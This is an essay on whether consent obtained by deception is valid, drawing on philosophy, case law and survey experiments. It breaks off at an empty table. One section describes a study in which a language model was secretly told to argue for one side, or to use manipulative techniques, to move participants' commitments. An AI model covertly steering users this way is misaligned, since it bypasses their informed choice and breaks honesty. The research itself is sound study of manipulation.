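# Whether consent survives deception: ordinary judgments, theory, and the standard for AI persuasion

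## Consent, deception and manipulation

Consent is agreement that allows another person to do something they would otherwise have no right to do. Philosophers, lawyers and the general public disagree about whether consent obtained by a lie is valid. Suppose a man tells a homeowner he has come to read the meter, and she lets him in. He doesn't work for a utility and only wants to look around, and she would have turned him away had she known.

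On one view, she did not consent to his being there. She agreed to admit a meter reader, and he was not one, so he is trespassing. On the other view, she did consent, because she saw who was on the doorstep, nobody forced her, and she told him to come in. People who hold the second view can still think the man wronged her, but by lying to her rather than by entering without permission. The legal scholar Roseanna Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), lists the false meter reader among the standard examples of trespass, yet her experiments suggest that in such cases most American adults think the deceived person did consent.

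### What consent does

The legal theorist Heidi Hurd, whom Sommers quotes, writes that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". (A battery, in law, is an unlawful touching of another person.) The physical events in each pair may be much the same, since guests and intruders can both walk through the front door. The difference is whether the person whose house or body it is has given permission.

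The bioethicists David DeGrazia and Joseph Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, explain consent as a waiver of rights. A competent patient has a right that nobody cut into his body, so a surgeon who operates without his permission assaults him. When he consents, he waives that right against her, but only for the cuts the operation needs, and the operation is no longer an assault. Because the waiver is narrow, it matters exactly what the person agreed to, and a lie makes that hard to tell. When a homeowner lets in a man who falsely claims to be a meter reader, it is unclear whether she waived her right against a visit by a meter reader or against a visit by the man in front of her.

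Valid consent does not have to be wise. Someone can validly agree to a lip piercing and regret it within the week. Conversely, a patient whose doctor lied to him may not have consented to an operation, even if it was the best thing for him. DeGrazia and Millum insist on distinguishing whether consent is valid from whether the choice is good, because a person's right to decide includes a right to decide badly, and a good outcome does not show that anyone respected that right.

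### Assent and valid consent

*Assent* is saying or thinking yes, whether or not the yes has moral or legal force. *Valid consent* is agreement that changes what others may do, so that an act that would have wronged the person no longer does. The homeowner plainly assented, but it is disputed whether she gave valid consent.

Theorists usually name three defects that can reduce consent to mere assent, and Sommers gives a legal example of each:

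- **Coercion** removes the freedom to refuse. Sex that someone agrees to at gunpoint is rape.
- **Incapacity** means the person is not competent to decide. A will is voidable if the person who signed it has apparent dementia.
- **Deception** removes knowledge the person needed. A man who poses as a doctor and lays hands on someone for a "medical exam" commits battery.

DeGrazia and Millum reach a longer list by asking what valid consent requires. The person must have the capacity to decide. The other party must disclose what she knows to be relevant and what the person would reasonably expect to hear. The person must understand what he is agreeing to, must agree voluntarily, and must give the authorization, by a word, a signature or a nod. Deception violates the disclosure requirement, and they argue that it also makes the consent involuntary, because the deceiver has taken control of the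 decision.

On their account, ignorance alone does not invalidate consent. They imagine a man called Diego who has a sore neck. A friend offers to "crack" it, Diego agrees, and the friend innocently twists it too far. They think Diego's consent was valid, though both men were foolish. Now suppose an osteopath offers the same twist, knowing that it goes beyond the safe range, and doesn't tell him. Diego knows exactly as much as before, but his consent is invalid because the osteopath used his ignorance to get his agreement. The defect in consent is therefore something that one party does to the other.

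The *canonical view*, as Sommers calls it, holds that consent is invalid if the person was deceived about something material, meaning something that matters to their decision. On this view, a patient has not consented to surgery if the doctor lied about its side effects, a volunteer has not consented to a study if the investigator misrepresented it, and the homeowner has not consented to the busybody's visit. The clearest cases involve a *deal-breaker*, a fact that would have made the person refuse had they known it. An Indiana court stated the rule in 1891: "Consent obtained by fraud is, in law, equivalent to no consent." Most philosophers who write about consent accept some version of this view, and judges often repeat it, although courts do not follow it everywhere.

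### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Deception is only one way to try to get someone's consent. DeGrazia and Millum distinguish three ways of changing how a person sees a choice without changing the options, and illustrate each with a doctor and a patient.

*Persuasion*, on this definition, is an attempt to affect someone's decision through the honest use of reasons. Suppose a patient with lower back pain is considering surgery. His doctor explains the evidence for surgery and for physical therapy, as well as the side effects, and reminds him that his pain comes and goes and will probably ease within a couple of weeks. He decides against the operation, as she thought he should.

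*Deception* means deliberately getting someone to believe what one takes to be untrue. Suppose a surgeon tells a patient that the side effects of an operation include infection, bleeding and pain, but leaves out the risk of a stroke, knowing that he will take the list as complete. She has deceived him without lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Unlike deception, lying does not have to succeed, so a statement that nobody believes can still be a lie.

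*Manipulation* is the hardest of the three to define. DeGrazia and Millum use a narrow notion, motivational manipulation, which means intentionally causing someone to act on desires that he would not, on reflection, consider a sufficient reason to act. Suppose a patient asks his doctor to send his records to a new practice. She sighs and tells him how bad she feels that he is leaving, and he stays out of guilt. Many other writers use the word more widely, for influence that works by misleading people or bypassing their reasoning. The wider sense is more convenient for comparing cases because it covers both the guilt trip and the false meter reader.

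Research on AI complicates the terminology. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour, and "rational persuasion" for the honest kind. They count deception as a type of manipulation, whereas DeGrazia and Millum treat the two as separate.

Deception and manipulation should be kept apart, at least when analysing a case, because a lie need not exploit any weakness in the person who hears it. The homeowner reasons well: the utility has to read the meter, this man has come from the utility, so she should let him in. The second premise is false, and she believes it because he lied to her. Deception doesn't require a false statement either. In an example that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has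 seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with Valentino the night before.

A person can manipulate someone without saying anything false or leaving a false impression of the facts. The guilt-tripping doctor, for example, may feel exactly as bad as she says. DeGrazia and Millum also describe an experiment in which patients in a clinic's waiting room watched one of two videos about angioplasty, a procedure that opens narrowed arteries, and then said whether they would agree to it in a hypothetical case. One video ended with the statement that 99 percent of patients have none of the complications described. The other ended with the equivalent statement that one patient in a hundred has them. When the purpose of the procedure was only to relieve chest pain, significantly more of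 those who had watched the first video said they would agree. DeGrazia and Millum regard such framing as manipulative insofar as it leads people to give the risk too much or too little weight.

Theorists disagree about whether truthful manipulation of this kind invalidates consent. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a patient with treatable cancer who refuses chemotherapy because of the hair loss and nausea. His doctors learn that he is fond of a younger colleague, who reminds him of the daughter he never had, so they send her to talk to him. She laughs at his jokes, scolds him mildly and asks why he is putting off treatment, and he agrees to it because he wants to please her. His consent would be invalid if she had threatened him or lied about the side effects. But DeGrazia and Millum think it is valid, because he still had his options and all the information he needed to decide by his own values.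 According to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), also from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the opposing view that manipulation undermines consent is widely held in medical ethics. If DeGrazia and Millum are right, showing that someone validly consented does not show that nobody manipulated them.

### Why the question arises for AI systems

People now act on advice from conversational AI systems. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes these systems as increasingly taking part in users' decisions, and researchers have begun to study the commitments that follow. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Some participants discussed a question of public policy, finance or health with the company's Gemini 3 Pro model, which was instructed to argue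 for one side without revealing that goal. The researchers then asked them to make one commitment in principle and another involving money.

In one version of the experiment, the model was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, it was given the same sort of hidden goal but told not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. A participant in this second version might commit money after a conversation in which the model followed its instructions and said only true things. She would have heard mostly one side without knowing that the model favored it. It is not obvious whether she was manipulated, or whether her agreement counts as valid consent.

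Developers who want to forbid manipulation have to decide cases like hers. Some already mention manipulation or related ideas in the documents that describe their models and how they should behave. A prohibition clearly rules out an invented statistic and clearly allows a balanced account of the evidence. Cases in between need a test, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the problem of how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Philosophy has no ready answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation describes one family of theories that treats it as trickery and another that treats it as pressure. Trickery theories cover gaslighting, which makes people doubt their own judgment, but not a teenager who openly nags for a new phone. Pressure theories cover the teenager but leave out trickery that involves no pressure. Some philosophers,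 including Shlomo Cohen, conclude that the concept has no sharp boundary.

An AI system quickly runs into the blurred region when it has to frame information. If a user asks about an operation, the system has to report either that 90 percent of patients survive it or that 10 percent die, and if it gives both figures, it has to put one first. The entry uses the example of a crowded subway car to answer the argument that an unavoidable choice cannot be manipulative. Jones is bound to bump into somebody in the car, but that does not entitle him to bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Similarly, an AI system has to frame its answers somehow, but its reasons for choosing a particular frame may still matter.

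The standard definition of deceiving requires an intention, as do many definitions of manipulation, which makes them hard to apply to software. An algorithm that tries out different messages and keeps whichever sells most could end up using guilt trips that nobody chose. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) raises the same problem about systems whose influence no human user intended. One could drop the requirement of intention, or say that machines manipulate only in a loose sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes instead that influence is manipulative when it is exerted without regard for whether it gives people reasons.

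Whether a user consented and whether an AI manipulated her are questions that can have different answers. Even if ordinary people would say that she consented, it doesn't follow that the AI's influence was acceptable.

### Three separate questions

Whenever one person gets another to agree to something, we can ask whether the one who agreed consented, whether the persuader acted wrongly, and whether the influence was manipulative.

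The answers can diverge. DeGrazia and Millum describe a nurse who asks a patient for permission to draw blood. The patient mishears, thinks he is asking whether she feels comfortable, and says yes. She has not consented, but the nurse has neither manipulated her nor acted badly in asking. The cancer patient's case is nearly the opposite. His doctors manipulated him, but DeGrazia and Millum hold that his consent was valid, and that the manipulation may have been justified if the treatment would do him enough good and no less objectionable method would have worked. Others may reject one of those verdicts and keep the rest. *The Ethics of Generative AI* is stricter about good intentions, arguing that a desirable goal does not remove the ethical problem if the process bypasses reasoning or consent.

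Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence, even though doing so would reduce the three questions to two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry separates the question of which influences are manipulative from that of when manipulation is wrong, and gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. His conduct seems both manipulative and justified, which would be a contradiction if "manipulative" meant "wrong".

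People also distinguish consent from wrongness in their ordinary judgments. Sommers asked participants to rate the two on separate scales, and those who strongly condemned a liar often still said that his victim had consented. So someone can think that the homeowner consented to the false meter reader's visit without excusing him. He also manipulated her if misleading a person is enough to count as manipulation, but not if manipulation has to work on a desire that she would not, on reflection, have wanted to act on.

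## What philosophy and law say about deceived consent

Defenders of the canonical view must explain why a single false belief about the supposed meter reader's purpose cancels the homeowner's permission. Philosophers have offered several explanations, which lead to different conclusions when the lie is trivial or when nobody lied. Courts have departed from the canonical view in ways that are hard to reconcile with one another.

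### Korsgaard and Feinberg

Kant held that we must never treat another person merely as a means. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, in a passage that Sommers quotes, takes this to rule out treating people in ways they could not possibly consent to. Suppose a man borrows money and promises to repay it, but does not intend to. If the lender believes him, she agrees to a loan, but no loan is taking place. If she knows he is lying, she may still hand over the money, but then she is giving it away and his lie has achieved nothing. She cannot consent to what he is really doing, because his plan works only if she does not know about it.

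This argument shows that the borrower wrongs the lender. The canonical view needs a further step, because the homeowner could consent to the man's visit without consenting to his lie. Korsgaard supplies the step when she writes, "If I am deceived, I don't know what I am consenting to." But the homeowner knows part of what she is consenting to, so we still need to know which facts a person must have right to consent.

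Critics have also asked whether the Kantian test condemns too much. Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, starts from the problem that Kant's ethics seems to leave people powerless against evil, because it holds them to the same high standard whatever others do. *Respectful Lying* (2016) goes further and argues, against Korsgaard, that a lie to an innocent and competent person can sometimes respect her autonomy.

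The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg started from voluntariness instead. Someone who mistakes arsenic for table salt and sprinkles it on his eggs has, in one sense, chosen to eat arsenic. Feinberg called such a choice "completely involuntary", even if nobody lied to the man, because he chose something other than what he meant to choose. On this reasoning, a deceived person's agreement fails because she too got something she was not choosing.

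In a later article on fraud, Feinberg described a "spectrum of voluntariness", on which deceptions differ in strength much as threats do. One ranking he considered depends on whether the deceiver leads the victim to expect a harm she has to avoid or only a benefit she would like to have. On this view, a lie can influence a decision without making it involuntary.

### Dougherty's argument about deal-breakers

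The philosopher Tom Dougherty leaves no such room. Dougherty (2013), in *Sex, Lies, and Consent*, takes up the area of life in which people seem most forgiving of lies. He attacks what he calls the Lenient Thesis, that it is only a minor wrong to deceive someone into sex about such things as one's natural hair color, occupation or romantic intentions. His main argument is short:

1. It is seriously wrong to have sex with someone who has not validly consented.
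2. Anyone who deceives another person into sex has sex without that person's valid consent.
3. Therefore, deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong.

"Deceiving someone into sex" has a technical meaning here. The deception must concern the sexual encounter, which includes the other person, and conceal a deal-breaker. A man who pretends to admire a stranger's umbrella to start a conversation has not deceived her into sex if the truth about the umbrella would not have changed her later decision to have sex with him.

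Few people dispute that sex without consent is seriously wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a book on sexual consent, judges how wrong it is largely by the harm it is likely to do. Dougherty replies with the case of a carer who has sex with a comatose patient. The patient may feel nothing, suffer no injury and never find out, but the carer has still done something terrible. Dougherty thinks the absence of consent explains this better than the likelihood of harm to such patients. Harm can make the wrong worse, just as trespassing in a garden is worse if the trespasser also ruins the flower beds.

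The claim that deceived people do not consent is more controversial, and Dougherty defends it in three ways. He first asks how his opponents would decide which lies rule out consent. Nearly everyone agrees that a man who impersonates a woman's lover in the dark does not have her consent. Someone who thinks a lie about a job is different must hold that some features of a sexual encounter are central and others peripheral. But people disagree about which features are central. Religion is one example, and Dougherty mentions a Palestinian man who pleaded guilty in Israel after telling a Jewish woman that he was Jewish and unmarried. Dougherty thinks only the person whose consent is at issue should decide what is central. If so, anything that would have made her refuse is central, including the man's job.

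Dougherty's next argument uses a case that isn't about sex. Aisha wants to bring her Chihuahua into the apartment of a friend who she knows loathes Chihuahuas. She tells him her dog is a Great Dane, and he gives her the key. When he finds the Chihuahua, Aisha points out that he agreed to let in her dog. Dougherty thinks this is no defense, since agreeing to admit some dog is not agreeing to admit that one. This holds even if the friend never said he disliked Chihuahuas. If Aisha had been unsure of his tastes and lied just in case, she would still have lied to get around a possible refusal, so she could not claim his permission.

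The remaining argument rests on Dougherty's *Intentions Thesis*, a general account of consent according to which the rights we waive are the rights we intend to waive. Our intentions have limits that we never spell out. A woman who sets out to buy a puppy does not intend to buy a rabid one, even if rabies has not crossed her mind. Likewise, if an act has a feature that would have made someone refuse, it falls outside the limits of what she agreed to. A liar who conceals such a feature therefore does something his victim never agreed to.

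Dougherty acknowledges that his account has an odd consequence. Candace asks to store some antique skis in Courtney's basement, and Courtney says yes. Neither knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known, so on Dougherty's account her consent is invalid, even though nobody deceived her. He accepts this and says that Candace's ignorance excuses her. He has since given up the Intentions Thesis, the view that intentions alone fix what a person consents to. Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, reports that Dougherty's 2021 book *The Scope of Consent* treats consent as a public act, which requires outward behavior. The argument from the Chihuahua does not depend on the Intentions Thesis, as Dougherty pointed out in 2013.

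### Weak and strong deal-breakers

The philosopher Neil Manson objects that Dougherty treats all deal-breakers alike. In *How not to think about the ethics of deceiving into sex* (2017), Manson returns to the idea of a spectrum. He proposes that deception invalidates consent only when it affects a person's decision strongly enough, which depends on how easily she might have agreed while knowing the truth.

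Manson thinks deception invalidates consent only when it hides a strong deal-breaker. Suppose a woman would rather not sleep with older men, and a man who knows this dyes his hair. She finds him attractive and witty. Had she known his age, she would have turned him down, but only just, and in a slightly different mood she might have changed her mind about older men. His age is a weak deal-breaker. Now suppose a devout woman would rather die than sleep with someone outside her religion, and a man lies to her about his faith. His faith is a strong deal-breaker, because she would not realistically have agreed had she known the truth.

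Manson can therefore explain lenient opinions without saying that hair color is trivial in itself. Most people do not care much about it, so lies about it usually conceal a weak deal-breaker. For someone who cares about it enormously, the same lie could invalidate consent. This answers Dougherty's demand for a way to separate central from peripheral features that respects each person's own values. Manson admits that this leaves the problem of where to put the threshold, but he notes that we already have that problem with threats.

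Jubb (2017), in *Consent and Deception*, also defends the lenient view. He thinks we should distinguish more and less serious deceptions, both in sex and in other areas of life. He adds that when sexual deception is seriously wrong, its effect on consent may not be the only reason.

### What the other person must disclose

In *Lies, Control, and Consent* (2018), the bioethicists Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum agree with Dougherty about liars but not about Stalin's skis. They argue that his account makes valid consent far too hard to get. When there is a substantial chance that someone's consent is invalid, they point out, the other party has a duty to check. A doctor whose patient seems confused after a blow to the head must find out whether the patient is able to decide, even if that means a delay and a psychiatric evaluation. Now suppose Owen and Riya are about to have sex after a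 successful first date. Some fact about Owen would quite likely put Riya off, such as his vote at the last election or his fondness for *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*. If any such fact would invalidate her consent, they ought to spend at least an hour questioning each other first.

Bromwich and Millum also argue that Dougherty's account fails to distinguish violations from regrets. Suppose Owen truthfully tells Riya that he is married, and she sleeps with him against her principles. The next day she feels wretched, and she would have refused if she had known how bad it would feel. The poor decision was her own, but Dougherty's account seems to imply that her consent was invalid. A defender could reply that only facts that already hold when a person consents should count, but Bromwich and Millum call this restriction ad hoc because people usually consent to something in the future. Without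 the restriction, the account would also imply that if Owen had lied about being married and Riya later found that she didn't mind, her change of heart would make her earlier consent valid.

Bromwich and Millum argue that Dougherty confuses two requirements for valid consent, understanding by the person who consents and disclosure by the other party. Dougherty holds that deception undermines consent because the victim fails to understand, so on his account innocent ignorance undermines it just as much. Bromwich and Millum hold that deception undermines consent because of what the deceiver does with the information he has.

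Bromwich and Millum illustrate this with Yadira, who wants fifty dollars from Dashawn. She could threaten to post intimate pictures of him online. He might then agree to pay, but she would have taken control of his decision by a means she had no right to use. Or she could tell him that she is collecting for child refugees, whom she knows he worries about, and keep the money. Bromwich and Millum say that she controls him just as surely this way, because she knows which fact will decide the matter and lies to him about it. On their view, his consent is invalid because it is not voluntary.

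On this account, a lie invalidates consent if it conceals a fact that would have decided the other person's choice, and the liar had reason to think it would. Candace knew no more about the skis than Courtney did, so she could not control Courtney's decision, and the consent is valid. Owen and Riya need not question each other as long as neither lies about something that matters to the other. The same idea explains why DeGrazia and Millum treat the osteopath and Diego's friend differently.

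Bromwich and Millum also reply to Manson. A liar might tell his victim that the truth would not have bothered her if her life had gone slightly differently. She could answer that he deceived her in the life she has. He had as much control over her as he needed. Threats come in degrees because we ask how much pressure it would be reasonable for a person to resist. Bromwich and Millum see no corresponding scale for lies that succeed.

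This is a good objection to measuring deal-breakers by how easily things could have been different. It is less decisive against the idea behind Manson's proposal, because one could instead measure deal-breakers by how much the victim minds. Even then, Bromwich and Millum could accept that some lies wrong their victims more than others and still deny that consent survives the lesser ones.

Another explanation of these cases is that the deceived person gave valid consent, but to something else. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa (2021), in *Not What I Agreed To*, use the example of a man who secretly removes a condom. His partner validly consented to one sexual act, and he performed another. They appeal to conventions about meaning to decide what a person has agreed to, so they can say that a white lie does not make sex nonconsensual, even if the other person would have refused had she known the truth.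 Dougherty (2013) holds that a lie does make sex nonconsensual whenever it conceals a deal-breaker.

### Whether false beliefs reduce autonomy

Most of these arguments assume that deception matters because it damages autonomy, a person's power to direct her own decisions. The philosopher James Stacey Taylor argues that acting on a false belief about a deal-breaker, or in ignorance of one, does not by itself make a person less than fully autonomous. This contradicts a common account of how deception damages autonomy, which he calls the Standard View.

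Taylor gives the example of Canadian campaigners who oppose paying people for blood plasma because they believe payment would make the supply smaller and less safe. He thinks they are mistaken, yet they seem as self-directed as anyone else when they choose a goal, work out how to reach it and lobby the government. Similarly, Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they think the Bible forbids them, while Catholics accept transfusions because they think it does not. At least one group is wrong, but we don't usually conclude that its members cannot make autonomous decisions about their treatment.

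Taylor's main argument uses the example of Seamus, a Scotsman who knows raccoons only from cartoons and believes they are a few inches long. In America he sees some ordinary raccoons, takes them for monsters and calls the police. The Standard View implies that Seamus was not fully autonomous when he called, but would have been if raccoons really were tiny. Taylor finds this absurd, because the size of raccoons cannot determine whether Seamus directs himself.

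He also points out that the existence of a better option can be a deal-breaker. Suppose a man agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he prefers, is available. If that ignorance reduced his autonomy, then almost any choice of less than the best available option would reduce autonomy too.

None of this excuses deception. Taylor describes a patient who will not take any drug with sexual side effects, and a doctor who wants him to take one for his blood pressure. If she lies about the side effects, she makes his decision for him, and he is not autonomous. If she mistakenly believes there are none, he is still autonomous. In a third case, a lazy doctor knows about the side effects but gives the patient a list that omits them. This doctor does not care whether the patient takes the drug and would tell him the truth if he asked. Taylor thinks this patient also remains autonomous, because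 the doctor is not trying to control his decision. All three patients have the same false belief, but on Taylor's view only the one who was lied to loses his autonomy. Bromwich and Millum say something similar about control.

Taylor disagrees with them about consent, which he thinks requires more knowledge than autonomy does. In one example, a patient whose religion forbids anyone to cut human skin agrees to a lung biopsy, believing that it involves only a tube down the throat. Her doctor does not know that she has misunderstood. Taylor says that she decided autonomously but did not consent to the incision. He also agrees with Dougherty's earlier view that Courtney did not consent to storing Stalin's skis. He makes an exception for ignorance of alternatives. If Jenny lies to a man that Jack is unavailable, and the man then agrees to date Jill, Taylor thinks the man has consented to the date,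 but his consent lacks authority because Jenny controlled his decision.

Taylor's dissent therefore offers little support for the view that the homeowner validly consented. The fake meter reader set out to control her decision, and he lied about the visit itself. Taylor denies only that her false belief would have made her less autonomous if she had formed it on her own.

### Fraud in the factum and fraud in the inducement

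Lawyers have traditionally limited the rule that fraud defeats consent by distinguishing two kinds of fraud. *Fraud in the factum* is deception about what the act itself is, while *fraud in the inducement* is deception about the reasons for agreeing to it. Where courts apply the distinction, only fraud in the factum invalidates consent.

*Commonwealth v. Stratton*, a Massachusetts case of 1873, illustrates fraud in the factum. The victim agreed to eat food, but not the harmful substance that someone had secretly put in it. The court treated the deception as battery, calling it "a fraud upon her will, equivalent to force in overpowering it".

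*People v. Fitzpatrick*, decided in New York in 1890, illustrates fraud in the inducement. A young man boarded a ship to Mexico after hearing that he would work on a railroad for 35 American dollars a month. The job paid one dollar a month, in Mexican currency. He knew where he was going and what kind of work he was supposed to do, and the lie was about the pay. The court held that this was not kidnapping, calling it "a shabby trick, but not a crime".

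The distinction is hard to apply when one compares *Fitzpatrick* with a New York case from two years earlier. John De Leon persuaded a young woman to board a steamship to Panama by promising her a job as a governess, when he meant to put her to work in a brothel. The court held that his fraud negated her consent and that he was guilty of kidnapping, although she too knew that she was boarding a ship and where it was going. One can say that De Leon lied about the nature of the journey and that the Mexican recruiter lied only about the wages. But one can also describe both lies as false promises about a job at the destination, and the distinction does not determine which description to use.

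Rape law has the same difficulty. Courts have generally recognized two frauds as serious enough to invalidate sexual consent: passing off sex as a medical procedure and impersonating a woman's husband. *No Way Around Consent* (Dougherty 2013) summarizes the criticisms of the legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld, who doubts that these frauds can be separated from ordinary lies. He asks why a doctor who presents sex as professional care commits fraud in the factum, but a false lover who presents it as emotional care does not. And if impersonating a husband changes the nature of the act, then perhaps a married man's impersonation of a bachelor does too. Dougherty adds in his earlier article that the other person is part of any sexual act, so a lie about that person is a lie about the act.

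### How far courts follow the rule

Outside rape law, fraud in the inducement usually defeats consent. Someone who gets money, a contract or entry to a house by lying about his occupation cannot normally rely on the other person's agreement. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner offered an economic justification, arguing that it costs a swindler less to refrain from fraud than it costs his victims to protect themselves against it.

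Yet Sommers collects many exceptions. In *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Co.* (1995), a federal appeals court held that undercover reporters who posed as patients and carried hidden cameras into a clinic had not trespassed. Sommers cites the same decision for the rule that a busybody who poses as a meter reader does trespass. In 1999, another appeals court considered journalists who had used false résumés to get jobs at Food Lion, a supermarket chain, to film how it handled food. It reached a similar result, rejecting the idea that a lie on a résumé makes a successful applicant a trespasser on her first day at work.

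Courts also disagree about deception in police searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches without a warrant, but officers may search a home if the occupant consents. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit allows officers to gain consent by posing as civilians, but not by identifying themselves as officers and lying about why they have come. A search may therefore be more likely to be upheld when the officer conceals more. The Eleventh Circuit was more permissive in 2017, when a divided panel accepted a credit-card fraud suspect's consent even though officers had visited him on the pretense of following up a burglary he had reported. In the Fifth Circuit, a government agent's deceit makes such a search unreasonable. Many American jurisdictions allow police to falsely tell a suspect during an interrogation that they have evidence against him.

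Sommers reported in 2020 that most states did not treat sex obtained by lying as rape, and that in most jurisdictions the victim could not even sue for damages. She describes Mischele Lewis, a New Jersey nurse who became engaged to a man who had lied to her about his name, profession and past. Lewis was pregnant when she looked in his wallet and discovered who he was. A web search showed that he was a swindler who had served time for bigamy. She went to the police hoping he would be prosecuted for a sex crime, but New Jersey law did not treat what he had done as sexual assault.

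Many scholars attribute this to rape law's history of protecting a woman's chastity more than her choices. Under that approach, a woman willing to sleep with a man outside marriage had little left for the law to protect. Sommers accepts this history but doubts that it explains everything, because sexist attitudes do not explain why courts think Food Lion consented to the reporters' presence. She suggests that judges may share an ordinary concept of consent, under which people can consent despite many lies. Her experiments suggest that this concept resembles the factum doctrine.

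There are also practical reasons for leniency that do not depend on whether the victim consented. It can be hard to prove what a seducer said, whether he meant to deceive, and whether the truth would have changed the victim's decision. Wertheimer thinks sexual deception is worse than social norms suggest, but he allows that the law may sensibly leave the risk of deception with the person who hears the lie.

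### Rubenfeld's riddle

Rubenfeld presented the legal inconsistency as a riddle. Many reformers believe that rape law exists to protect sexual autonomy, so that sex without valid consent is rape. Elsewhere in law, deception about anything material usually invalidates consent. If both principles apply to sex, then Smith rapes Jones if she sleeps with him only because he falsely says that he went to Yale. Hardly anyone believes this, even though it follows from two principles that many people accept.

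Rubenfeld concludes that rape is not fundamentally a crime against sexual autonomy. He proposes that it violates a right to *self-possession*, or physical control over one's own body, which slavery and torture also take away. The victim of a lie keeps that control, so on this view Smith is not a rapist. Rubenfeld also argues that the opposing view has two awkward results. If lies invalidate consent, a man who rapes only models could complain that his victim had raped *him* by falsely telling him she was a model. Wearing makeup, hair dye or flattering clothes on a date would also become suspect, since all of these can deceive.

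Dougherty replies that Rubenfeld's account must also rely on consent. Some people willingly give up physical control during sex, for example by letting a partner tie them up. To avoid calling this rape, Rubenfeld has to ask whether they consented, and his own argument implies that a lie can invalidate that consent. If Jones let Smith tie her up only because she believed his lie that he went to Yale, his conduct would become rape when he picked up the rope, and it is hard to see why using a rope should make that difference.

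Rubenfeld's principle also excuses people whom nearly everyone wants to punish. Daniel Boro posed as a doctor and told women that they had a fatal blood disease, which they could cure by having sex with a man injected with a special serum. He then had sex with them, posing as that man. Raymond Mitchell telephoned women, pretended to be their partners, and persuaded them to leave the door open and wait for him in bed, blindfolded. These women kept physical control of their bodies, so under Rubenfeld's principle there was no violation.

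In *No Way Around Consent*, Dougherty "reluctantly" accepts the conclusion that Rubenfeld wanted to avoid. Someone could be guilty of rape by deception for falsely saying that he went to Yale, if the lie was material and lawmakers could overcome the practical problems. Dougherty is not entirely satisfied with his own answers to Rubenfeld's objections, but he thinks it would be worse to let Boro and Mitchell go unpunished. The offense could be a lesser one than forcible rape, and he would prefer to call it something else, such as sexual misconduct. On his view, wearing makeup would remain lawful if it made no difference to anyone's decision, and so would much silence, because concealing a fact is not always deceiving someone about it.

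Both writers assume that lies about Yale and lies about being someone's husband must be treated the same way. Manson would reject this because, for most people, a partner's identity is a much stronger deal-breaker than his education. Tilton and Jenkins Ichikawa would reject it if convention makes the partner's identity, but not his college, part of what a person agrees to. Either approach would allow a legislature to punish Mitchell and spare Smith, but the legislature would then have to specify which lies to punish. Lawyers have not agreed on an answer. When the Criminal Law Reform Now Network, a British group, consulted on sexual consent, deception and mistake in 2021, it set out ten alternative proposals for reform.

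## Survey experiments on whether a deceived person consented

Both sides in these disputes appeal to what seems obvious about particular cases. Sommers tested how people with no theory to defend judge such cases. She wrote short cases, or vignettes, in which one person lies to get another to agree to something, and asked American adults online whether the deceived person had consented.

### How the cases are built

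In a vignette called *Single*, Ellen and Frank meet in a night class and go on several dates. Ellen makes it clear that she won't sleep with married men. She asks Frank whether he is married, he lies and says no, and she agrees to sleep with him.

Sommers built the other cases to the same plan. One person has a deal-breaker, and the other knows what it is and tells an outright lie about an existing fact. The first person agrees because they believe the lie. So Frank knows that he is acting against Ellen's wishes. Sommers left out mistakes, exaggerations, evasive answers and broken promises because she wanted cases on which theorists of consent would largely agree. On Dougherty's account, Ellen never agreed to sex with a married man. On Bromwich and Millum's, Frank took control of her decision by lying about the fact that settled it. Sommers expects Bromwich and Millum, like many other theorists,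 would put Ellen's consent at zero.

A few scholars think a deceived person's consent can still be valid. The legal scholar Deborah Tuerkheimer, whom Sommers quotes in a footnote, imagines a woman who wants a long-term relationship and unknowingly sleeps with a married man. Tuerkheimer is willing to call the woman's consent valid, and thinks the wrong done to her differs in kind from the wrong of sex without any consent.

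The narrow design makes the answers easier to interpret, but it means Sommers did not test omissions or half-truths, such as a surgeon's silence about the risk of a stroke or an adviser's one-sided choice of evidence. Her experiments therefore cannot confirm the natural guess that people who see consent despite an outright lie would also see it despite a silence.

Respondents answered most of the consent questions on a sliding scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). An average of 77 therefore measures how fully the group thought Ellen consented, not the percentage who thought she did. In *Single*, they also rated how wrong Frank's behavior was and how likeable he was, so someone who despised Frank could record that without denying that Ellen consented.

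### Lies to lovers, patients, suspects and buyers

One hundred people read *Single* and rated Ellen's consent at 77 on average. The most common rating was the maximum of 100, which 32 percent gave. Only 12 percent chose a number below 50. Participants also rated the wrongness of Frank's behavior at 85 and his likeability at 13.

Dougherty argues that deceiving someone into sex is seriously wrong because the victim has not consented. Most of these respondents accepted something close to his conclusion but rejected his reason. They presumably thought that Frank's lie to Ellen was bad enough to make his conduct wrong even though she consented.

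In a separate study, Sommers randomly varied who lied to whom. Respondents rated consent at 83 when Frank deceived Ellen and at 76 when Ellen deceived Frank, a difference that could be due to chance. She also wrote many other cases, each with a different lie. The table gives the average rating for some of them, along with the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the answers were.

| The lie | Respondents | Average consent (0–100) | Standard deviation |
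|---|---|---|---|
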